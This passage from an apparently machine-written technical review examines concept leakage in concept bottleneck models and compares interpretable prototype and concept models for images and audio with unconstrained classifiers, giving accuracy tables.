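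Those smaller drops in accuracy give only a rough estimate of the leakage in photographs. Almudévar and colleagues measured how much of the uncertainty about an unlisted property the concept scores remove, beyond what the true concepts remove. The penalty cut this share from the plain CBM's 28% to zero on MPI3D, but only from 18.5% to 17.6% on CIFAR-10, so most of the leakage there remained. On CUB, the strongest penalty also lowered concept accuracy by half a point, which explains some of the lost label accuracy.

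By the same measure, concept embedding models (CEMs) unexpectedly retained more outside information on MPI3D than the unconstrained network, 43% compared with 35%. The scores of plain CBMs on Shapes3D also unexpectedly resolved 21% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which had nothing to do with the task.

Rounding concept scores to hard values doesn't stop all leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random boundaries, captured more about the digit pictures than one might expect. On CUB, a network that recognises the species can also output that species' whole pattern of concepts as hard values. When Saralajew and colleagues rounded a CEM's scores and chose the species whose pattern differed in the fewest concepts, the choice was right 70.5% of the time.

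### What a probe recovers from the scores

That lookup was part of the CUB audit. The audit's main experiments test why CBMs identify far more birds than the 37.5% that a classifier identifies from each image's true concept labels.

Saralajew and colleagues first tested whether the displayed scores are enough to explain a model's predictions. They froze each trained model, fitted a linear probe to predict the species from its concept scores, and compared the probe's accuracy with the model's. All figures are percentages, and gaps are in percentage points.

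| Training labels | Model | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Gap | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species-level | CEM | 76.9 | 69.7 | 7.2 | 69.5 |
| Species-level | CBM | 72.6 | 69.0 | 3.6 | 68.5 |
| Per-image | CEM | 67.5 | 52.2 | 15.3 | 38.8 |
| Per-image | CBM | 58.2 | 57.2 | 1.0 | 52.1 |

The CEM's remaining accuracy comes from the lists of numbers that its label predictor receives. Given those lists instead of the scores, the probe reached 75.0% with species-level labels and 68.6% with per-image labels, close to the CEM's own accuracy.

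The CEM's 7.2-point gap may overstate the bypass. A plain CBM has no such lists, yet it shows a gap of 3.6 points with the same labels. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of the plain CBM's gap arises because its label predictor was trained together with the backbone, while the probe was trained afterwards. A similar effect could account for some of the CEM's gap. The CEM's 15.3-point gap with per-image labels is harder to explain this way, because the plain CBM's gap with those labels is only one point.

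The rounded scores in the last row are enough to identify 52.1% of birds, well above the 37.5% that can be identified from the true labels. Averaging out the annotators' mistakes probably explains some of the difference, but the rest must come from something in the photographs other than the annotated concepts.

### Shrinking the view

Saralajew and colleagues tried to find out what that something is by restricting how much of the picture each concept score could depend on. They used BagNets, networks whose features each cover one small square of the 224-pixel-wide picture, and took each concept's best match anywhere in the picture as its score. They trained the networks on species-level concept labels, without the species names, and then used a probe to predict the species from the frozen scores.

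| Backbone | Region behind each feature | Concepts correct | Species recovered from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in ordinary concept scores comes from outside any small patch. With BagNet-33, classifying birds from the scores is about as accurate as classifying them from the annotations.

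Worse concept detection also contributes to this fall. Out of 112 concepts, ResNet-50 gets about 5 wrong per photograph, BagNet-33 gets 11 and BagNet-9 gets 27. A square nine pixels wide can't contain a wing's shape or a pattern of stripes, so the networks limited to the smallest regions lose legitimate evidence as well as shortcuts. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge this loss and note that changing the backbone may alter more than the size of the region. They treat the experiment as evidence of where the information enters, not as an exact breakdown of a CBM's accuracy.

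The effect of joint training is easier to interpret because the backbone stays the same. When BagNet-33 was also trained to predict the species, the species accuracy recovered from its concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

Information also leaks through the overall size of the features. In a standard CBM, a concept score is the product of two vectors' lengths and a measure of how closely their directions agree. The lengths explained 99.7% of the variation in the scores, so when the features are large, many concepts activate at once. Fixing both lengths at 1 stopped this, but species accuracy in that experiment fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.

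### Heads in place of wings

A score based on a small patch can still use the wrong patch. CUB marks the positions of body parts, so Saralajew and colleagues could check whether the strongest patch for a concept lay within about 34 pixels of the part that the concept describes. They compared BagNet-33 models trained on the two kinds of label.

| Part the concept describes | Near the part, species-level labels | Near the part, per-image labels |
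|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the model predicted concepts about bodies, wings and tails mostly from the head. This shortcut works because the head identifies a bird species very well, and any feature that identifies the species predicts all 112 labels. Per-image labels weaken the shortcut because they vary within a species. The model located legs and tails badly with both kinds of label, perhaps because these parts are small and near the edge of the bird. The test covers only concepts that the model correctly predicted as present, so it can't show where false detections come from.

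Earlier work had found signs of the same problem in heat maps. Margeloiu and colleagues showed that the concept "wing pattern" relied on the whole bird and that "leg colour" didn't rely on the leg, though they cautioned that heat-map methods might be unsuitable for concept models. In chest X-rays, *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) found that models trained on class-level labels used nearly the same regions for every concept, while models trained on per-image labels used distinct regions for different concepts.

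The audit's last test works on any model. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept describes and measured how much the concept's score fell. For BagNet-33, scores fell by 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.08 when they blurred a random area. For a CEM, scores fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.017 for a random area. Yet blurring the part changed the CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and a user could learn almost nothing from the concept scores about why.

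The head again accounts for part of BagNet-33's larger response. Blurring the head lowered the model's scores by 0.76, while blurring other parts lowered them by only 0.14. The two models also differ in backbone and cropping, so comparing a relevant part with a random area within each model is safer than comparing the two models with each other.

The audit covers one dataset and one list of concepts, but its recommendation applies more widely. Saralajew and colleagues ask researchers to report the model's accuracy alongside what a probe recovers from the concept scores and what the concept annotations alone can achieve.

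### The case against leakage

Almudévar and colleagues give two reasons to remove leakage even when doing so lowers accuracy. If a concept's score also carries other information, the concept's name no longer explains the score. Correcting the score also becomes ambiguous, because it changes both the concept and that other information. They therefore see the lower accuracy of their cleaned models as a sign that predictions rely less on hidden information, not as a fault.

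Their experiments with corrections partly support this. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, minimal CBMs with a low or medium penalty gained the most from partial corrections, while plain CBMs sometimes got worse as more of their concepts were corrected. On AwA2, where all the models leaked little, they responded to corrections almost identically.

*Measuring What Matters* reports a more extreme case, using 25 CUB species and per-image labels. A CBM trained on human labels identified 39.6% of the birds, and 70.6% after a simulated user corrected every concept. A label-free CBM, trained on CLIP's labels, started at 84.8% and fell to 44.5% after the same corrections, so its high accuracy depended on its own particular concept scores. This was a single run, and the same phrase may also have meant different things in the human labels and in CLIP's, which would make corrections harmful even without leakage.

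### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga prefers an accurate model to an inaccurate one when an incomplete concept list can only partly explain either. He objects to calling leaky models uninterpretable without a definition that an experiment could test, but he doesn't claim that leakage is always harmless.

He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Let Y be the label, X the picture, C the true concepts and R the extra information in the model's representation. The first condition is *sufficiency*:

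I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

Here I is mutual information, and the bar means "when one already knows". The extra information must include everything the picture shows about the label that the concepts omit. In the four-species example, R would have to distinguish C from D.

The second condition, *localisation*, is that the component of the representation that a correction overwrites should add as much information about the label to the rest of the model as the true concept adds to the other true concepts. If the belly's contribution is all in the belly component, correcting that component corrects the belly's whole effect on the prediction, but if another part of the model holds a copy, the correction is incomplete.

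Espinosa Zarlenga's training remedy targets sufficiency directly by penalising label errors made when all concepts have their true values. He can't optimise localisation in the same way, but he argues that it follows because it is the simplest solution. A network that receives the true belly value in a fixed place doesn't need to learn a second copy.

To test this, he took an ordinary network with no bottleneck and chose 22 of its internal numbers, one for each of 22 CUB concepts. He trained the network only to name the species correctly when he replaced these numbers with the concepts' true values, not to predict the concepts. Correcting the numbers then improved the network's predictions, and the numbers came to track their concepts, with an average score of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing. The remedy also explains why his model with 500 unnamed numbers weighted the concepts so much like an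 independent CBM. Without it, the two models shared only about two of their five largest weights per species.

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, a separate variable for useful information that the concepts omit, which would keep that information out of the named concept scores without lowering accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga's localisation condition requires much the same separation. The camps still disagree about whether an explanation is good enough when information outside the named concepts can determine the prediction.

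### When a correct correction makes things worse

Sufficiency and localisation turn out not to guarantee safe corrections. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, proved that a model can satisfy localisation exactly and sufficiency as closely as one likes, and still get worse by any amount when a user corrects a concept. (Espinosa Zarlenga is a co-author.)

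For example, suppose the concept predictor usually misses the yellow belly of species D when the bird faces away, and a side channel signals that the bird is facing away. During training, the label predictor learns that "no yellow belly, facing away" means D and "yellow belly, facing away" means C. If a user then corrects the belly to yellow for a photograph of D facing away, the label switches from D, which was right, to C, because the label predictor had learned to rely on the concept predictor's mistake.

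The proof shows that harm is possible but doesn't show how common it is. It also uses squared error on a numerical label. Squared error has no upper limit, so "any amount" doesn't apply to the accuracy of a bird classifier.

Verghese and colleagues measured how often correcting concepts does harm on CUB. They drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts each and trained models with a side channel on every list. They then simulated corrections in 512 random orders, one concept at a time. They counted an order as harmful if the model's average loss rose above its uncorrected level at any point.

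Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss without Espinosa Zarlenga's remedy but lowered it with the remedy. Even then, 91.2% of the correction paths still contained a harmful stage. Few users would check all 50 concepts, so the intermediate stages matter more in practice than the final one.

Their own remedy adds a further penalty during training. It corrects a random set of concepts, then one more, and penalises the model if that last correction raises the loss. This lowered the share of harmful paths to 51.4%, while accuracy fell only from 78.2% to 78.1%.

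The share of harmful paths overstates the problem, because even a tiny rise in loss makes a path count as harmful. The worst rise along a path averaged 0.0054 with the first remedy alone and 0.0004 with both. But these are averages over all the test photographs, and they can hide much larger harm to individual predictions. Harm was also greater for lists that left more of the species information unexplained, and those are the lists for which Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage necessary.

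### Is the leakage on CUB benign?

To be benign, leakage should supply only what the concepts omit, let users correct each concept's influence, and not make partial corrections harmful. Whether it can meet the first condition depends on which CUB labels are used. The full list of species-level concepts omits nothing that leakage could supply, so any extra information can only compensate for concepts the model gets wrong. With per-image labels, the list is far from complete, and the CEM's 15.3-point gap there could reflect useful leakage.

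The audit gives reason to doubt the second condition. When blurring a wing changes the predicted species but hardly changes the wing's score, evidence about the wing seems to reach the label without passing through that score. The test is indirect, because localisation concerns information inside the model and blurring also changes the picture in other ways. Still, it suggests that correcting the score would leave part of the wing's influence on the prediction in place.

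Simulated corrections on CUB can easily miss this problem. In most studies, including Espinosa Zarlenga's, the simulated user enters the species-level value, which points to the right species even if the "black wing" score tracks the head. A real user would look at the wing and might enter something else. Saralajew and colleagues raised this concern but did not test corrections. Until someone tests corrections from people looking at individual photographs, the good results after correction on CUB are weak evidence that the leakage there is harmless.

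## Do interpretable audio models lag behind unconstrained ones?

Nearly all the comparisons so far use photographs or medical images. For sound, whether interpretable models lag depends on the task. Prototype models have matched or beaten ordinary classifiers at recognising birds and computer-generated voices, while models that work through named musical qualities or speech sounds have lost accuracy. There is much less evidence than for images. No audio dataset serves as a common benchmark the way CUB does for photographs, most tasks have been tested in only one study, and the studies use different measures, which rules out averaging their performance gaps.

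### From photographs to spectrograms

A backbone processes a spectrogram as it would a photograph. The animal-sound model in *Perch 2.0* (van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) converts five seconds of audio into a spectrogram of 500 time steps by 128 frequency bands, which its backbone reduces to a 5 by 3 grid of features. Each cell nominally covers one second of audio and a third of the frequency bands. A prototype for one cell might stand for part of a bird's call. The user can look at the matching patch of a training spectrogram and play the recording. Audio concepts are qualities that listeners can rate, such as how dissonant a piece of music is, or words for sounds, such as "splashing".

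Spectrograms differ from photographs in two ways that matter here. Height in a spectrogram represents pitch, so moving a pattern up changes the sound, whereas moving a beak within a photograph leaves it a beak. Sounds also add together, so two birds singing at once can both show up in the same cells of a spectrogram, and a model for outdoor recordings must be able to name several species in one clip.

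In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for Automatic Sound Classification*, Zinemanas, Rocamora and colleagues (2021) introduced APNet, an early design that uses prototypes of whole clips. They tested it on city noises, musical instruments and spoken words. To compare clips, APNet uses a similarity measure that depends on frequency. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2024), in *AudioProtoPNet*, describe APNet's results as comparable to those of the best black-box models.

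Whole-clip prototypes work less well when sounds overlap, because a clip of two species has to be close to the prototypes of both. APNet's developers found this hard to achieve in training. *Acoustic Scene Classification with Interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, a thesis, tests APNet on recordings of urban places. APNet beat the chosen baseline but did much worse than on its original datasets, which consist of foreground sounds. Adding prototypes was not an effective way to raise its accuracy. The new task may be harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much the prototypes reduce accuracy.

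### Nearly ten thousand bird species

Heinrich and colleagues built AudioProtoPNet, which uses prototypes of parts of a clip, and trained it on about 1.5 million five-second clips of 9,734 bird species. It matches prototypes to grid cells as ProtoPNet does, but it measures similarity by cosine and gives each species a separate probability:

probability = σ(b + w₁s₁ + … + w₅s₅).

Here s₁ to s₅ are the scores of the species' five prototypes, the weights w can't be negative, b is a constant that starts at −2, and the sigmoid function σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose b is −2, all the weights are 1, and the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The sum is 0.7 and the probability is 67%. If nothing matches, the sum is −2 and the probability is 12%. The probabilities of different species don't have to add up to 100%, so the model can report several species at once.

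The main measure is *class-mean average precision* (cmAP), which is the mean of the average precision for each species, so rare and common birds count equally. Suppose a species sings in two of five clips, and the model's scores for that species rank those clips first and fourth. The share of clips containing the species is 1/1 through the first rank and 2/4 through the fourth, so the average precision is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

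The table shows cmAP on seven sets of outdoor recordings. ConvNeXt is AudioProtoPNet's backbone with an ordinary classifier, and Perch is the predecessor of Perch 2.0.

| Test set | ConvNeXt | AudioProtoPNet | Perch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Basin | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Hawaii | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| High Sierra Nevada | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| France and Spain | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
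| Sapsucker Woods, New York | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Sierra Nevada | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

AudioProtoPNet beats its unconstrained counterpart on all seven. It is hard to attribute this to the prototypes, though, because the two models differ in other ways. Heinrich and colleagues first trained the backbone with the ordinary classifier for 10 epochs (passes through the training data). They then froze the backbone, replaced the classifier with prototypes, and trained this new head for another 10 epochs. The ordinary classifier got no extra training. The new head also raised the parameter count from 97.5 to 137.5 million, and it receives the whole feature grid, while the ordinary classifier receives only each feature's average.

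A smaller version with one prototype per species has 97.6 million parameters, about as many as ConvNeXt, and scores 0.40, so half of the lead remains without the extra size. Using ten or twenty prototypes per species gives the same score as using five.

The one-prototype version is also very close to a linear classifier. Both can compare each cell with a single list of numbers per species, but the one-prototype version then takes the highest result instead of the average. Its lead may therefore come from the change in pooling or from the additional training. Heinrich and colleagues did not include the comparison that would test this, an ordinary classifier that also takes the highest value and trains for 10 more epochs on the frozen features.

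### What averaging loses

The choice of pooling method matters for bird calls because they are short. Suppose a call gives a feature a value of 3 in one of 15 cells and 0 in the rest. Its average is 0.2, the same as for a faint hum at 0.2 in every cell. Taking the maximum instead distinguishes the two, giving 3 for the call and 0.2 for the hum.

Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?*, make the missing comparison with a different backbone, Bird-MAE. They trained it without labels by hiding three quarters of each spectrogram and having the network reconstruct the hidden part. They then froze the backbone and attached four kinds of head. An *attentive* head has no prototypes but learns how much weight to give each cell. The prototype head has 20 prototypes per species. Audio-MAE is a similar backbone trained on general sounds instead of birds.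 The table gives cmAP for the 21 species in the High Sierra Nevada set.

| Head | Receives | Audio-MAE, base size | Bird-MAE, base size | Bird-MAE, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | averages | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.133 |
| Small neural network | averages | 0.105 | 0.172 | 0.152 |
| Attentive | whole grid | 0.314 | 0.431 | 0.478 |
| Prototype | whole grid | 0.209 | 0.438 | 0.500 |
| Backbone fine-tuned too | whole grid | 0.431 | 0.521 | 0.553 |

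On the large Bird-MAE, the prototype head beats the linear probe by 0.37, but the attentive head achieves 94% of that improvement without prototypes. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from access to the whole grid. Prototypes add 0.02 on this backbone and less than 0.01 on the smaller one, and on Audio-MAE the prototype head does much worse than the attentive head. The prototype head has the practical advantage of needing about 430,000 trained parameters here, compared with 2.1 million for the attentive head. On another backbone, trained with SimCLR, the prototype head scored below even the linear probe on six of eight test sets.

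Rauch and colleagues also fine-tuned the large Bird-MAE with different heads. It scored 0.553 with prototypes and 0.532 with averaging, a gap of −0.02. This comparison is fairer than the one with ConvNeXt, because both versions could adapt the backbone. But Rauch and colleagues chose their settings on this test set, which could favour the head they were developing. In a preliminary test on general sounds, prototypes raised a fine-tuned Audio-MAE's mean average precision from 37.3% to 38.6%.

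### Prototypes for accuracy alone

By 2025, prototype heads had become a way to get higher scores. Perch 2.0 has a linear classifier, which receives averaged features, and a ProtoPNet head, which receives the feature grid. The ProtoPNet head has four prototypes for each of 14,795 classes. Training first fits this prototype head, then teaches the linear classifier to reproduce its predictions, a technique called *self-distillation*. The prototype head's predictions affect the backbone only through the linear classifier.

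Van Merriënboer and colleagues tested their final model on the bird recordings that Heinrich and colleagues had used to test AudioProtoPNet. Using the prototype head's own predictions, the model reached a cmAP of 0.431, compared with AudioProtoPNet's 0.423. They report no score for the linear classifier on these recordings, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, the prototype head gives up.

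They did compare the two kinds of head on BEANS, a benchmark of animal and other sounds, by training new heads on the frozen backbone. Over seven classification tasks, the prototype head averaged 84.0% accuracy and the linear probe 83.8%, with each ahead on some tasks. The prototype head scored higher on all five detection tasks, which involve finding sounds within recordings, with a mean average precision of 0.502 compared with 0.415 for the linear probe. Averaging can easily hide short sounds, so the detection results again fit the pooling explanation.

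None of these gains requires anyone to look at a prototype. The linear classifier in Perch 2.0 learns from the prototype head but gives users no prototype matches to inspect. Van Merriënboer and colleagues evaluate the prototype head only by its scores.

Heinrich and colleagues compared the prototypes of two species with published descriptions of their calls. For the mountain chickadee, one prototype represented the whistled song, two represented different parts of the "chick-a-dee" call, and one represented a gurgling song. The fifth matched several unrelated vocalisations. For the yellow-rumped warbler, one prototype represented its most common call, two represented the song, and one matched mostly background noise. Neither species had a prototype for its alarm call. An ornithologist could use this comparison to predict which calls the model will miss, but couldn't predict them from a cmAP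 of 0.42.

The boxes that mark each match on the spectrogram are less exact than they look. The team places them by stretching the small similarity grid to the spectrogram's size, the method that Carmichael and colleagues found unreliable for photographs. The team also did not test whether listeners hear a resemblance between a prototype and the sounds it matches.

### The cost of explainability in music

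The best audio evidence on concept models comes from predicting the emotion that a piece of music conveys. *Towards Explainable Music Emotion Recognition* (Chowdhury, Vall and colleagues, 2019) measured the "cost of explainability", which is the score of a network that predicts emotions directly from a spectrogram minus the score of one that predicts concepts first. The study used 360 film soundtrack excerpts that experts had rated on eight scales.

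Their seven concepts are melodiousness, articulation, rhythmic stability, rhythmic complexity, dissonance, tonal stability and how minor the harmony sounds. Musically trained raters compared pairs of excerpts, guided by questions such as which one they felt like singing along to. A linear layer predicts the emotions from the concept scores.

The next table gives the correlation between predicted and human emotion ratings, where 1 is perfect. The two-stage and joint models are CBMs trained sequentially and jointly, respectively. The first column of results is for a linear model that receives the human concept ratings instead of the audio.

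| Emotion | Human concept ratings | Direct network | Two-stage | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence (how positive) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Energy | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Tension | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Anger | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Fear | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Happiness | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Sadness | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Tenderness | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
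| Average | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

On average, the explainable models scored 0.05 lower than the direct network with two-stage training and 0.01 lower with joint training. Human ratings of the concepts predict emotion better than the direct network does, so for most emotions the concepts are good enough and the difficulty is in estimating them from audio. The joint model's estimates correlate with the human ratings at 0.79 for articulation but only 0.34 for rhythmic stability.

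For anger, however, the human concept ratings reach only 0.65, so the seven concepts leave out something that makes music sound angry. Both concept models score higher, which suggests concept leakage, though part of the difference could also come from noise in the human ratings. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't test for leakage.

Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* and found a gap of 0.06 instead of 0.01. They held back a tenth of the excerpts for a final test, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues had only training and validation excerpts. On the test excerpts, the direct network scored 0.73 and the joint concept model 0.67. Widmer is a co-author of both studies.

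They also trained a control that had the same narrow layer of seven numbers but wasn't trained to match those numbers to the concepts. It scored 0.70, so the narrow layer lowered the score by 0.03, and making its numbers match the concepts lowered it by another 0.03. Koh and colleagues ran the same kind of control for birds, and their narrow layer lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. That layer had 112 numbers, so it restricted the network much less.

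These differences were measured on only 36 excerpts, a tenth of the 360. A correlation of 0.7 measured on 36 items has a standard error of about 0.09. Averaging over eight emotions and testing every model on the same excerpts makes the comparison more precise than that, but a difference of 0.03 could still change with another 36 excerpts. The ten training runs behind each score don't show how much it would change, because they varied only the network's starting weights. When Hoedt and colleagues recreated the original data splits, they got 0.88 for the direct network and 0.80 for the concept model, a gap eight times the original estimate. The concept model scores lower in all these estimates, but the size of the gap remains uncertain.

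### What the music model gains

Hoedt and colleagues mainly asked whether concepts make a model harder to fool. They altered each test spectrogram slightly, in the way that most increased the model's error. Error rose sharply for the direct network and the control, but much less for the concept model. The control has the same narrow layer as the concept model, so the protection must come from training on the concepts.

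The usual defence is *adversarial training*, which includes such altered inputs in the training data. It made the direct network about as robust as the concept model but lowered the network's correlation from 0.73 to 0.67, the same as the concept model's. Someone who needs a robust model may therefore give up no accuracy by choosing the concept model, which also takes less computing but requires the concept ratings.

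The concept model's advantage may come from its extra training data rather than the bottleneck, since it learned from 5,000 snippets with concept ratings that the other models didn't use. Comparing it with a network that learned the concepts only as a second task would separate the effect of the ratings from that of the bottleneck. The significance test also overstates the evidence, because it seems to count 36 excerpts in ten runs as 360 independent results.

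### Which program is speaking?

*Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro, 2026) used prototypes to identify which text-to-speech system had produced a recording. It compared ProtoPNet's original design, built on the small ResNet18 backbone, with an ordinary ResNet18, and trained both on English speech. Because many of the systems are closely related, it ran the test once with 54 individual systems and once with 44 families of systems.

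| Task | Ordinary ResNet18 | Three prototypes per class | Six prototypes per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 systems | 86.25% | 87.48% | 88.06% |
| 44 families | 99.06% | 99.27% | 99.65% |

With six prototypes, the prototype version is more accurate than the ordinary network by 1.8 points for systems and 0.6 points for families. It makes 13% fewer errors for systems and 63% fewer for families. Negroni and colleagues trained the backbone and prototypes together, so their comparison tests the design more closely than AudioProtoPNet's, which used a frozen backbone. However, the prototype version also has an extra layer and extra losses, and the team reports only one score for each version. For families, the other four versions they tried scored between 98.8% and 99.0%, just below the ordinary network.

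The explanations are coarse because the backbone reduces four seconds of speech to a grid with 13 columns and three rows, so a prototype can indicate only low, middle or high frequencies. For 38 of the 44 families, the most important prototype lay in the high range, where earlier research had found most traces of speech synthesis. In most families, one prototype gave the strongest evidence for the large majority of recordings.

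In 38 other languages, the six-prototype model's accuracy averaged 60.5%, compared with 99.7% on matching English recordings. Much of the drop came from four families whose English training recordings all used the same speaker's voice, and accuracy was 89.1% without those families. The network had probably learned to recognise that voice in addition to the software. Negroni and colleagues didn't run the ordinary network on other languages, so their results don't show whether prototypes made this problem better or worse.

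### Comparing speakers sound by sound

Speaker verification means deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. *PhiNet* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases this decision on phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, because forensic experts compare voices that way. PhiNet also has to make its prediction from parts that a person can name, although it is neither a prototype network nor a standard CBM.

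To compare two recordings, PhiNet averages each phoneme's features within each recording and computes how similar the two averages are. The final score is a weighted average of these similarities, with one learned weight per phoneme. In one pair of recordings of different people, the "f" sounds were similar, but "f" had a weight of only 0.01. The "n" sounds differed and had the maximum weight of 1, which helped PhiNet correctly identify the speakers as different.

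Ma and colleagues' tests of different settings show that PhiNet is clearly less accurate than a black-box model, although they describe its performance as comparable. They measured the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people equally often. With three-second training clips from the VoxCeleb1 dataset, it was 5.7% for PhiNet and 3.5% for ECAPA-TDNN, the black-box network that supplies PhiNet's lower layers. PhiNet's rate was 2.1 points, or 60%, higher. Ma and colleagues also mention an earlier verification system with a true concept bottleneck, which they say lost significant accuracy because it had too few attributes.

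PhiNet's explanations have the same weakness as prototype boxes. Deleting a phoneme from the recording changed the error rate by a different amount than deleting that phoneme's similarity from the calculation. Ma and colleagues suspect that each phoneme's features also contain information from neighbouring phonemes, because the receptive fields are wider than a single phoneme.

### Describing a sound in a hundred words

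CLAP is the audio counterpart of CLIP and places sounds and text in one feature space. Zhang, Thomaz and Lu (2025), in *Transformation of audio embeddings into interpretable, concept-based representations*, used it to rewrite a sound's features as a mixture of words. Their vocabulary is the 2,000 commonest English tags from a large sound collection. If z holds the sound's features and the columns of C hold the features of the words, the method finds weights w, none of them negative, that minimise

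‖Cw − z‖² + λ‖w‖₁.

The first term makes the mixture resemble the original features, and the second, the sum of the weights, sets most weights to zero. To classify the sound, the method compares the mixture Cw with a phrase for each class, such as "This is a sound of rain". The unconstrained baseline compares z with the same phrases. In the fine-tuned versions, one trained linear layer first adapts the features to the task. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

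| Dataset | Original features | Words | Original, fine-tuned | Words, fine-tuned | Best supervised model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanSound8K (city noises) | 82.3 | 82.8 | 89.7 | 90.0 | 90.1 |
| ESC-50 (environmental sounds) | 93.9 | 93.7 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 99.1 |
| Vocalsound (coughs, laughs and similar) | 80.0 | 82.1 | 86.5 | 85.5 | 92.9 |
| TUT2017 (places) | 53.8 | 55.6 | 61.5 | 64.7 | 64.9 |

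Using the words instead of the original features barely reduces accuracy, and most of the differences are within the reported margins of error. The fine-tuned version scores 0.1 to 7.4 points below the best supervised models. The small gap between the words and the original features is unsurprising, because the method chooses words to reproduce those features and uses 90 to 100 of them per sound. Zhang and colleagues found that 20 to 40 words gave similar accuracy, still far more than the five concepts per class that Srivastava and colleagues recommend for images.

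Some of the words are also poor explanations. For a recording of someone pouring something metal into a dish, the three most prominent were "rainstick", "gold" and "rattling". For recordings of beaches, the top words included "splashing" and "children", but also "beach", the name of the class. Oikarinen and colleagues removed such phrases from their concept lists for images, because detecting "beach" does not explain why a model predicted "beach".

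## Have the gaps narrowed as backbones and datasets have grown?

For images, the accuracy gap has usually been smaller with newer backbones, in some cases only a few tenths of a percentage point, but the relative excess error has not fallen steadily. Only comparisons on the same backbone are relevant here, and in several recent papers the unconstrained baseline is weak.

### One task on four backbones

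Tapli and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of this kind, training concept bottleneck models (CBMs) on ImageNet100 with every pairing of four frozen backbones and four vision-language models. The backbones were ResNet-50, the kind most earlier CBMs used; DINOv2 and Franca, which were trained on images without labels; and Perception Encoder, which was trained on images paired with text. All the CBMs used the team's non-linear concept predictor, the same 4,751 concepts and the same training settings.

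The table shows the results with concept scores from CLIP and from SAIL. Accuracies are in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

| Backbone | Linear probe | CBM, CLIP | Gap | Excess error | CBM, SAIL | Gap | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30 | 89.16 | 2.14 | 25% | 85.56 | 5.74 | 66% |
| DINOv2 | 92.72 | 92.22 | 0.50 | 7% | 89.28 | 3.44 | 47% |
| Franca | 94.10 | 93.66 | 0.44 | 7% | 88.40 | 5.70 | 97% |
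| Perception Encoder | 96.56 | 95.84 | 0.72 | 21% | 93.56 | 3.00 | 87% |

With CLIP on ResNet-50, the probe gets 8.70% of the pictures wrong and the CBM 10.84%, a gap of 2.14 points. With Perception Encoder, the error rates are 3.44% and 4.16%, a gap of 0.72 points. The gap has shrunk by two thirds, but the CBM still makes 21% more mistakes than the probe, compared with 25% more on ResNet-50.

With SAIL, switching from ResNet-50 to Perception Encoder lowers the probe's error rate from 8.70% to 3.44% and the CBM's from 14.44% to 6.44%. The gap shrinks from 5.74 to 3.00 percentage points, but the CBM goes from making 66% more mistakes than the probe to making 87% more.

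With CLIP, the excess error drops to 7% on both middle backbones and then triples on the strongest, so the trend is not smooth. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so ImageNet100 has 5,000, and the CLIP gaps on the three newer backbones are 25, 22 and 36 pictures. Differences that small may be chance. The drop from ResNet-50, where the gap is 107 pictures, is much less likely to be. With SAIL, Franca has almost the same gap as ResNet-50, although its probe is nearly three points better.

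The results for the other two vision-language models, SigLIP and FLAIR, are similarly mixed. Averaged over all four, the gap falls from 3.3 points on ResNet-50 to 1.7 on Perception Encoder, while the excess error rises from 38% to 50%.

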